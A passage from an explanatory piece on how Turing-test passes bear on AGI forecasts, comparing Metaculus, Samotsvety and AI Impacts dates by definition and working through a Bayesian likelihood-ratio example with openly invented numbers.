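Another reply is that these tests were short and the argument concerns long ones. In a two-hour interview, experts would expose ELIZA within a few questions and probably Griffin-Lite within a few minutes. This defends the argument well, but it means that nothing published so far tests it.

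Skill in conversation may not carry over to everything else. IEEE Spectrum reported that leading language models in 2025 often made mistakes few people would make, such as miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". An adversarial judge would have used such mistakes to identify a model at once, but most judges in a casual test never found them.

Even an AI that passed as human in a long conversation might not have a large effect on the world. An AI as capable as a person could still cost more than the person it would replace, or regulators could keep it out of jobs it can do. Forecasters on Metaculus seem to mean something more dramatic by AGI, an economic upheaval that no conversation test measures. For five years after AGI arrives, they expect world economic growth of about 7.4% a year and a US employment-to-population ratio of 39.7%, compared with around 60% in recent years. Only 35 people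 answered the growth question, and 28 answered the employment question.

### AGI dates and their definitions

The table shows why anyone who quotes a date for AGI has to quote the definition too. The panel's forecast is for a single skill, not AGI, but it shows how much earlier a narrow milestone can be reached.

| Forecast | What counts | Median date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A Turing test of moderate difficulty, a test of common sense in language, a school maths exam and an Atari game | September 2027 | 2026 |
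| Metaculus, general AI | A two-hour adversarial Turing test, wide knowledge, programming and assembling a model car | November 2030 | 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | April–May 2026 |
| Samotsvety | An adversarial Turing test against a top-5% person with access to experts, read "in spirit" | 2041 (average of eight medians) | January 2023 |
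| AI Impacts survey | Machines outdo people at every task | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey | AI can automate every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

The dates differ by 71 years, and 56 of those years separate the answers to two wordings of the question in the same survey. Matching forecasts can be just as misleading. A trader on Manifold remarked that its AGI forecast and Metaculus's had both reached 2030, "with different definitions though".

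Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has four requirements, one of which is passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ended in 2019. In the finals, each judge met one chatbot and one person per round and had 25 minutes to question them. A chatbot had to fool two of the four judges to win silver, and none came close in 2018. A post about the prize describes this as the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. When the post appeared, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that a system meeting all four would exist by July 2024, and its author couldn't imagine how that would happen. The question was still open two years later.

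The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has since moved only slowly. In a copy from August 2025, the median was April 2027, less than five months earlier than the latest one. The latest forecast also needs correcting for dates that have already passed. It gave a 25% chance of success before 23 September 2026, and no qualifying system has appeared. Removing that 25% puts the median in October 2028.

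Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how long after that milestone AGI will arrive. In autumn 2025 the median answer was 1.3 years, with a range of 1.1 to 2.8. Only 41 people had answered, and the question is worded on the assumption that the test will be passed before AGI arrives, which Sempere rejects.

The 1.3-year answer also doesn't fit the other Metaculus forecasts. If the silver test is the last requirement to be met for weakly general AI, the latest median date for passing it is about September 2027. Adding 1.3 years gives early 2029, almost two years before the median for general AI. The mismatch could come from a different definition of AGI or from the small number of forecasters, so the 1.3 years is a poor basis for converting one date into the other.

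Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for general AI. The January 2030 date is approximate because it comes from adding medians, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But a forecaster could consistently believe that superintelligence will come first, because the general AI question requires a system to assemble a model car, and an AI might outthink everyone before it can do that. The question's rules set a harder milestone than the word "general" in its title suggests.

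Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an article in which four academics argue that, by reasonable standards, current AI systems are generally intelligent. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". By their definition, AGI is already here, so an AI passing a video test in the future can't be a sign that AGI is coming.

Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave median dates for AGI ranging from 2034 to 2060. The average is 2041, but two late dates pull it up, and the middle of the eight is 2038. On average, they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The group warns that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

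### How far a pass should move an AGI forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the pass if AGI is near) / (chance of the pass if it isn't)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If a pass is about equally likely either way, the ratio is near 1 and the pass is weak evidence about AGI, however impressive it looks.

Suppose that in September 2026, just before Tavus announced Griffin, a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI would match people across most cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, an outcome called "AGI near" here. The next table shows how a reported pass in one of four tests by the end of 2027 would change that forecast. All the chances in the table are invented.

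| Test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | AGI forecast after a pass | AGI forecast after no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute video call, judges expect a person | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% | 26% |
| Ten-minute video call, informed judges | 50% | 25% | 2 | 46% | 22% |
| Two-hour typed test, expert adversarial judges | 40% | 4% | 10 | 81% | 21% |
| Two-hour video test, expert adversarial judges | 20% | 1.6% | 12.5 | 84% | 26% |

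The forecaster starts with a 30% chance, or odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. The one-minute pass multiplies those odds by 1.2, giving 0.51, or a 34% chance. The two-hour typed pass multiplies the starting odds by 10, giving 4.3, or an 81% chance.

The one-minute ratio is close to 1 because a pass depends mostly on good faces, good timing and a company that wants to publish a result, and all three could easily exist in 2030 without AGI. If the odds that AGI has arrived grow by a quarter each year, the one-minute pass moves the forecaster's median from October 2034 to the end of 2033, while the two-hour typed pass moves it to before the end of 2030.

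Readers who disagree with these numbers can substitute their own. The third column matters most, because a pass is more convincing when the test is harder to pass without AGI. The 4% for the two-hour typed test allows for a specialized impostor, a flawed test, or a false claim like those made about shorter tests. If careful rules and an independent organizer cut it to 2%, a pass would raise the AGI forecast to 90%.

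An AI is much less likely to pass a two-hour video test than a two-hour typed one, but passing on video as well adds only three percentage points to the forecast that AGI is near. In this example, an AI that has passed the typed test has a 50% chance of also passing on video if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. These chances are close because a convincing face is evidence of good video engineering and little else. A forecaster who mainly cares about AGI should therefore watch for the typed result, which will probably come first.

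When most developers refuse to let their models pose as people, the lack of a pass can be weak evidence that AGI isn't near. Suppose that in this example their refusal cuts the chance of a two-hour typed pass from 40% to 10% if AGI is near and from 4% to 1% if it isn't. A pass would still raise the forecast from 30% to 81%, because the ratio of the two chances is still 10. But if 2027 ended without a pass, the forecast would fall only to 28%.
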